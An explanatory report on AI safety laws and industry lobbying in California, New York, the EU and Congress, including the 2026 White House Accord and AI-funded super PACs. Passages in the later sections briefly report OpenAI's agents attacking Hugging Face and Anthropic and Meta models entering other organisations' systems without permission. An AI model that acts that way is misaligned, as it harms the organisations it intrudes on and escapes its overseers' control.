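Even the corrected bill would have made open release riskier for developers. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that a company had not taken reasonable care if it released a dangerous model whose safeguards were so easy to remove. Supporters could answer that discouraging such releases is the point of a safety law, and that existing negligence law might lead to the same verdict. But open models also let universities and small firms study and build on systems they could never afford to train, and a bill that discouraged their release would have hurt these groups.

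The strongest argument that the bill would have hurt start-ups is that many of them depend on models that larger companies release. Lofgren warned that companies might "simply not release models in California", as CoinGeek quotes her, which would have hurt start-ups there even though they had no duties under the bill. Nobody could say how likely this was. California is a very large market to abandon, but a company could easily threaten to do so without meaning it. The common claim that the bill regulated start-ups was wrong, because hardly any of them spend $100 million on training a model. Li's warning that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models was mistaken for the same reason.

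### What the amendments changed

Wiener rewrote much of the bill in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, listed the changes in an overview, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) independently reported the main ones:

- The attorney general could fine a developer only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.
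- Civil penalties for false statements replaced the penalty of perjury.
- The Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, disappeared, and an existing agency took over its most important tasks.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance".
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model had no duties under the bill.

The first change mattered most. Under the earlier draft, a company that ignored its own safety plan could have been fined before anything went wrong. After the change, the threat of a fine put much less pressure on a careless company to improve before an accident. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous practice, but Calvin acknowledges that California courts set a high bar for such orders.

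This is also the clearest example of successful lobbying. Earlier that summer, Anthropic had written that it did not support the bill in its current form and proposed a list of changes. It objected mainly to two provisions, among others, that let the state sue before any harm had occurred and created the Frontier Model Division. Wiener changed both. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Wiener said he had addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

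State officials may already have agreed with Anthropic about the regulator, since they often dislike the expense of a new agency, and Calvin mentions concern about "institutional overhead". Some of the other changes fixed defects. A version from May let someone alter another company's model as much as they liked without becoming responsible for it, and the limit on fine-tuning settled who was liable. The switch from perjury to civil penalties probably made little difference, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and juries convict even more rarely. Not every amendment weakened the bill. One required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety plans and audit reports, which previously only the regulator would have seen.

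The concessions won over almost nobody else. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition six days after the amendments. A day later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), saying the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. In a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, members of Congress thanked Wiener for the changes but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". People who think states should not regulate AI development at all have little reason to change sides when a bill's details improve.

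### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he rejected two arguments that opponents had used (Newsom, 2024). He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he said that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when nobody used the model in a risky setting.

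Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered too few models, whereas companies had said it would burden too many developers. But exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. If that had been the decisive flaw in the first bill, he should have vetoed the second as well. The more important difference between the bills is that SB 53 cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

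The burden on the industry probably influenced the governor more than his veto message suggests. He began the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him and said the bill would have put the state's position as a global hub "at tremendous risk" (CalChamber). Lobbyists certainly encouraged this fear, but a governor whose budget depends heavily on taxes on technology wealth would have felt it without them. Unlike the amendments, the veto can't be traced to any particular request.

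Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state develop better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). One was Li, who had opposed the bill and had recently co-founded an AI start-up, World Labs. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called for outside verification. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect the industry, though a critic could call Li's involvement academic capture.

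### SB 53: publish instead of prevent

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, left out the parts of SB 1047 that companies had disliked most. Developers do not have to prove that they can shut a model down, and cloud-computing companies do not have to check who their customers are. The law does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and it also protects whistleblowers. The largest fine is $1 million per violation.

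In September 2025, shortly before the final votes, legislators removed another safeguard from SB 53, a requirement that large developers hire independent auditors starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later and was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill.

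In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European ones. The final law has a much narrower provision that lets the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. This partly matches OpenAI's request, but any legislator who wanted to avoid duplicate paperwork could have proposed it without OpenAI's influence.

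Most of the retreat from SB 1047 can be explained without new lobbying. Wiener needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had already vetoed the stricter bill and whose experts had recommended more transparency. The industry's biggest influence on SB 53 may therefore have been indirect, through its part in the earlier veto. The removal of the audits is harder to explain this way, because the experts had favoured outside verification. Lobbying may have been responsible, or Wiener may have been cautious about sending Newsom another bill with compulsory audits.

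David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. The text of SB 53 doesn't support this charge well, since the bill's heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. A milder version is more plausible. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors bear the same expense. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, so a law requiring one would cost it very little. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Bloomberg that the company would have preferred a federal standard but supported SB 53 because Congress was so slow.

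### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, later became a target of the industry's election advertising.

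Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to sign New York's RAISE Act, and did so only after legislators agreed to pass a second bill with her changes. She reportedly first proposed replacing almost the whole text with the wording of California's SB 53. The compromise is somewhat stricter than SB 53, but it no longer prohibits the release of any model.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul |
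|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties fall on** | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| **Can it stop a release?** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
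| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Trade associations and venture capitalists had lobbied against the bill, and some of their complaints went beyond self-interest. Clark, whose company supports regulation, said in June 2025 that some definitions were unclear and that fines of millions of dollars for technical breaches could endanger smaller companies. A $10 million fine would hardly affect Google but could seriously hurt a young company that had spent most of its money on one large training run. The switch from spending to revenue addresses this problem, but it also lets a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and few customers escape the main duties.

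Hochul's changes gave opponents much of what they wanted, but she also had her own reason to make them. When she signed the bill, she presented it as a common standard with California, and a governor who worries about driving companies away has good reason to copy a law they already obey. If the industry had dictated the terms, New York would probably have adopted California's deadline for incident reports too. Hochul instead kept the shorter deadline and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. There is good evidence that she weakened the bill in the direction companies favoured, but much weaker evidence that their lobbying was the cause.

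### The European Union's AI Act

When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the draft regulated uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. As negotiators discussed adding some, OpenAI sent officials a paper, which Time magazine published in 2023. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even though people could put it to high-risk uses.

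European companies joined the lobbying later. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticized the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral, then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the Act. Interviewees also described attempts to widen the exemption for open models and to raise the threshold of computing power above which the strictest rules would apply. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

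That attempt failed, and the final Act requires every maker of a general-purpose model to document it. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the maker also has to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The companies did better on two smaller points, since the Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves and frees open models from some of the paperwork unless they are among the most powerful.

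Both results match what companies asked for, but neither proves that lobbying worked. The Commission had chosen to regulate uses before OpenAI wrote its paper. Many researchers without a financial stake also wanted to protect open models, and so did governments that hoped to depend less on American technology. France in particular already had reason to want a successful AI company of its own, and lobbyists could appeal to that wish.

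In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and companies evading existing law or interpreting it in disputed ways. The study is a useful catalogue of companies' tactics but weaker evidence of their effect, because someone who says that a rule will stifle innovation may be right, and may also fail to persuade anyone.

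The later amendment of the Act is a better test, because companies put a specific request in writing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues note that by October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation. In November the Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus, and a version of it became law in July 2026.

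The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 12 to 16 months, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported. This was a shorter delay than the companies had asked for. They got no delay on the rules for general-purpose models, since the Commission's power to fine the makers of those models began on 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. Officials also had a practical reason to postpone the high-risk duties. The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, and regulators might have hesitated to enforce the rules without them even if there had been no lobbying.

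## Why does the industry want one federal rule, and how near is it?

A company that defeats an AI safety bill in one state may face a similar one elsewhere within a year, as companies did when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Congress could settle the matter for the whole country at once. Under what lawyers call pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all.

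### One rule can mean several things

The effect of pre-emption depends on what the federal law puts in place of the state laws. Deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents are a simple example. New York's law allows 72 hours, and California's allows 15 days. The federal laws in this table are invented.

| Federal law | Deadline in New York | Deadline in California | Deadline in a state without a rule |
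|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 hours | 15 days | None |
| Strict standard: 24 hours, overriding all state rules | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Weak standard: 30 days, overriding all state rules | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Ban on state rules, with nothing in their place | None | None | None |
| Minimum standard: 15 days, but states may be stricter | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |

The 24-hour law and the 30-day law would both be "one national standard", but a safety advocate might welcome the first and would fight the second. A minimum standard, which lawyers call a floor, gives companies much less of what they want, because they still have to obey the strictest state's law.

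A weak federal law would add little in states that have no rule of their own, because the same few companies sell the same frontier models everywhere. People in Texas, for example, can already read a safety framework that a company published to satisfy California. The law would also take away a good deal in states that have stronger rules, such as New York.

### Fifty laws, or three?

President Trump adopted the industry's argument in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he says is especially hard on start-ups. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, thinks such a patchwork would make America fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

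The best argument for a federal rule is that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so when California regulates how a company builds one, it also decides for people who can't vote in California. This would be true even if no other state had an AI law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations Trump sent to Congress that March, makes a related point by calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

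Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* replies that these are reasons for Congress to regulate AI, not reasons why states cannot. If Congress did regulate it, most people would have good reason to prefer the federal rule, since the whole country elects Congress. Until then, overriding California's decision would leave no decision in its place. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that states have been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled.

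Just Security also accuses the industry of telling legislators that ordinary law already covers AI, as Jensen Huang of Nvidia does, and then telling courts that this law doesn't apply when someone sues. In cases over suicide and violence, for example, chatbot developers have argued that product liability law doesn't cover chatbots because they are services, and that developers owe no duty of care to people who use a chatbot for therapy. Companies are entitled to any defence the law allows, but each successful defence of this kind weakens the claim that existing law is enough.

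The figure of fifty also overstates the number of state laws on catastrophic risk. In September 2026 the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, named three states with frontier safety laws: California, New York and Illinois. New York's law is similar to California's, and both put their main duties on large developers. These companies can easily afford to follow the stricter of the two. Most of the duties don't apply to start-ups.

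Businesses that use AI face much more of a patchwork than those that build it. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*, a law firm's advice to employers, lists Colorado's AI Act, notice rules in Illinois and compulsory bias audits in New York City, all of which can affect a company that screens job applicants with software. Yet the main federal proposal of 2026 would still let states regulate the use of AI and would only stop them from regulating how developers build it. It would relieve small developers of a few duties, such as California's requirement to publish a summary of training data, but the largest companies would gain most.

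### Two defeats in Congress

The first attempt came in 2025, when the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill without proposing federal rules to replace the state ones. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* explains that the Senate could not simply copy the ban because of the Byrd Rule. Budget bills of this kind need only a bare majority, and the rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore replaced the ban with a requirement that states suspend their AI laws to remain eligible for additional federal broadband money.

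Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, argued that the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the plan, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

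Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried that the moratorium would block state laws protecting children, agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed during a 27-hour voting session, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, so Cruz must have voted against his own proposal. The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked pre-emption, because supporters had little reason to defend the moratorium in public once the deal had failed.

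In November Trump asked Congress to try again by adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, led the late push. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Some of the proposals contained narrow federal standards, so this attempt fell between a weak federal rule and none.

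Republicans on the defence committees resisted, as did Democrats. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, and fellow Republican Josh Hawley called it "terrible". The final text left the provision out, MeriTalk reported. In both attempts, supporters attached pre-emption to a bill that legislators could hardly refuse to pass, which suggests they doubted that pre-emption could pass alone.

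### An order instead of a law

Nine days after Scalise's remark, Trump signed the executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he used lawsuits, money and federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it would lose part of their broadband money.
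- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrode state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The order cites one state law as an example, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it says may force models to give false results. It also tells the commerce secretary to look for laws that make developers disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A lawyer could try a First Amendment argument against California's SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure requirements.

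Carrying out the order was difficult. The task force was set up on time, on 9 January 2026, but the commerce department missed its 11 March deadline for the list of state laws, according to Holland & Knight's *White House Releases A National Policy Framework For Artificial Intelligence*. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the federal plans, and Colorado's threatened to sue. By June the campaign had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order, but Trump could veto it.

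### An investor inside the White House

The order gave Sacks, as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a part in nearly every step. He would advise the task force on which laws to challenge, the commerce secretary on which laws to list, and other agencies on which grants to withhold. He would also help write the recommendations to Congress.

Sacks was still a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded in 2017. He could hold both jobs because he was a special government employee, a category for temporary experts who may work no more than 130 days in any 365, or about two and a half days a week. Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out in a September letter that the ethics rules for such employees are looser because their work is supposed to be temporary, and that private employers may pay them for time they spend on government business. Critics doubted Sacks's count of the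 days he had worked because he was still in office more than a year after his appointment.

The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026. Six days later, Sacks said his time as a special government employee had ended, according to Bose, a Reuters reporter. He became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology and promised to keep promoting the framework. The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen and Huang (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*).

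Someone in Sacks's position doesn't need to lobby, because he drafts the proposal himself. His influence is easy to see, since the order and the framework both contain what the largest companies had asked for, but this doesn't prove that he acted for his own firm. He had long argued in public for light regulation, Trump agreed with him, and governments hire people from industry because they understand the technology. From the White House, he helped shape what the executive branch did, but he had less influence over Congress, which rejected pre-emption in the defence bill even though he led the campaign for it.

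The White House framework came close to proposing a ban on state AI regulation with no federal rules to replace it. In it, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", to stop states from regulating AI development, and to stop them from penalising developers when somebody else uses a model to break the law. It also asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from Georgetown University, concluded that the White House would probably prefer Congress to bar states from regulating AI development without regulating it federally.

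Just Security objects that "undue burden" has no settled meaning in pre-emption law. Judges use a similar test for state laws that interfere with trade, but they weigh the burden against the local benefits, and the White House proposed no such balance. Under its standard, a safety law that prevented a disaster could fail simply because compliance was expensive.

### The bills of 2026

Not all Republicans followed the White House. Two days before the framework came out, Blackburn published a draft that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it and would impose a duty of care on AI developers.

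The most important proposal was bipartisan. On 4 June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. The draft uses the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53.

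On paper, the draft is stricter than the state laws it would replace. SB 53 requires no audits and caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the draft allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Carson and the labour federation AFL-CIO still opposed it because it restricted the states, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions a safety group that thought it did too little about advanced AI. The opponents' strongest argument is that nobody knows what dangers will appear within three years. If the federal duties were badly designed, no state could fix the problem before the law expired.

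The drafters then split the proposal into separate bills, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven bills that contained most of the proposal. The safety rules went into a separate FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, soon after news broke of the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the act's rules the strongest yet proposed at the federal level. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December.

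The election changed the negotiations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the Act. She also wanted more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed, and she was prepared to proceed without him. Her version would replace the single national rule with a minimum that states could exceed, so companies would lose most of what had attracted them to the June draft.

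### The administration's partial turn

The White House's position also changed, though not always in the same direction. The March framework's one recommendation about the dangers of frontier models was that national security agencies should have the expertise to understand them and plan for them. In June Trump went further and ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of the risk of cyberattacks, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

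More serious incidents followed. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported a similar failure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic then called for a slowdown. Trump rejected both the slowdown and any new guardrails.

On 29 September he instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control the companies promised. They would monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to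 check it too, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. The text allows that legislators might eventually make it law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Several executives who attended the meeting with Trump, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

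The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the September Accord went in the opposite direction from the June order. That is true of the checking, which the June order gave to government officials and the Accord gives to auditors paid by the companies. But the Accord is closer to what safety advocates want than the White House's position in March, when it wanted to stop states from regulating AI development and asked developers for no safety measures against catastrophe. The Accord even goes beyond SB 53 by promising outside audits, though companies can be fined for breaking SB 53 and risk only embarrassment for breaking the Accord.

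The companies have since accepted some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that they would form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by that same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor, but it will be much harder for them to tell whether the auditor can see enough to find a problem.

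### What drove the turn?

Cyber risk is the best-supported explanation for why the White House acted at all. It was apparently the reason for the June order, and the Accord's clause about models that hack other systems closely matches what three of the signatories had just disclosed. But OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face after the June order, so that attack cannot explain the order. The incidents also cannot explain why Trump's policy became gentler to the companies as the failures grew more serious.

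Sacks's departure probably wasn't the decisive cause of the June order, which came about two months later. He left because of the limit on the number of days he could serve, and he kept an advisory post. If his absence had been decisive, the White House should have continued towards official testing, but it returned to self-policing in September without him in his old job.

Public opinion probably mattered too. Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the midterm elections, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. Signing an agreement on camera is a quick way for a president to respond to such voters without asking Congress for a law. Voters were apparently not satisfied. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC exit poll in which 65% of Democrats and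 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

The Accord, with outside auditors and no new law, is close to what Huang and Zuckerberg had been asking for. Amodei got less than he wanted, because he favours compulsory tests. The Accord's form suggests that company preferences influenced the terms, and the people who would have to keep the promises were present when Trump announced them. But no published company request matches the text in the way that Anthropic's letter matched the changes to SB 1047. Trump had also opposed binding rules on AI since he returned to office, so he may have chosen a voluntary agreement without any persuasion. The incidents explain the Accord's subject fairly well. Trump's own views and the companies' wishes explain its weakness, but the available evidence can't separate the influence of his views from that of their wishes.

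### The Congress that meets in January

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many bills on AI systems and data centres. Most of these bills treat federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed.

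Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would not override state law and would let people sue a developer when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. The bill is nearly the reverse of the White House's March proposal to protect developers from liability for other people's crimes. Some Democrats go much further. Greg Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus, has backed Yassamin Ansari's call for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

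Investigating will be easier than passing laws, because a committee can demand documents and testimony without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the inquiries that legislators have promised. One of the largest inquiries concerns Nvidia and the commerce department's approval of chip sales to China. Huang resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump. This inquiry has little to do with safety rules, but it will examine how much Huang has gained from his friendship with Trump.

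Any large law would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want a special committee on AI, for instance, but several incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' powers.

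The industry is in no better position. A ban on state rules could not pass without Democratic votes, and a strict national standard that overrode the states would need the kind of bargain that Trahan is backing away from. A new disaster or a frightened Republican party could change this, but one federal rule looks unlikely in the next two years, and the states stay in charge until there is one. Democrats gained six governorships in November and now hold 30. New rules on automated decisions take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January, two days before Congress meets.

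## What does the industry's election and advertising money buy?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's AI safety bills, will enter the House of Representatives in January 2027. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic House primary in June 2026 after a network of super PACs called Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. A rival network, Public First, supported both men.

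### Who pays for Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It promises in its mission statement to oppose "policies that stifle innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and it wants one set of federal AI rules to override state laws. The main committee passes most of its money to two others, Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. Koltai's Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), found that each had received $20 million of the roughly $52 million that the main committee had paid out by early November. A third offshoot, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who support data centres.

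Four people gave about 93% of the money that the Leading the Future network has reported receiving. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker of technology money, puts the network's total reported receipts at $80.8 million.

The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. It runs ads about issues instead of candidates and has urged Congress to adopt the White House's plan to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

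It can also be hard to see where the money goes. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance. In it, the Campaign Legal Center accuses Think Big and American Mission of sending over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. If that is right, voters can see which candidate the money was meant to help, but not who ultimately received it.

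### A plan borrowed from crypto

The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge says its method is to build a huge fund, punish candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and give money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Leading the Future copied this method and shares a strategist with Fairshake.

Attacking an opponent warns other politicians only if they notice, so it makes sense to spend heavily on one well-known target. A group that wants allies in office has more reason to back candidates who are likely to win anyway. In Louisiana and Oklahoma, for example, Leading the Future backed Senate candidates Julia Letlow and Kevin Hern, both front-runners with Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. It also backed Jay Obernolte,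 co-author of the draft Great American AI Act. He already agreed with the group about overriding state laws, so its support is no evidence that money changed his mind.

The network's spending fits this plan closely. By Citation Needed's count, it spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.3 million supporting Democrats and $8.2 million opposing Democrats. Almost all of the $8.2 million went toward opposing Bores, so the threat to punish supporters of regulation rests on one example.

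The AI industry's money helped both parties, and the White House was reportedly displeased that the industry was funding a group that supported Democrats. In March 2026 a former White House deputy chief of staff announced a more loyal alternative, Innovation Council Action, with a claimed $100 million and David Sacks's blessing. Nearly three months later, Transformer reported in *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* that it could find no record of the group spending anything on elections.

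### Meta's committees and the paid influencers

Meta funds its own political committees to influence the states, which have passed most of the country's AI laws. The Los Angeles Times reported in February that Meta had announced $45 million for a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for another in California. These sums are budgets and may not be spent in full. The first committee is bipartisan and exists partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

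Build American AI has tried to reach people who don't watch political advertising. On 1 April 2026 Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted a video of herself in front of an American flag, saying that AI let her focus on what mattered most and that the country should invest in American-made AI. She labelled it as an advertisement but did not say who had paid. A WIRED investigation, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, traced the money to Build American AI and found that the video was part of a coordinated campaign. Strahle's followers could not look up the sponsor as they could with a super PAC's television advertisement, which has to name the committee behind it.

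### The groups on the other side

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. It is structured much like its rival.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Spends on Democrats through** | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| **Spends on Republicans through** | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
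| **Nonprofit that can keep its donors secret** | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| **Largest known donors** | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic |

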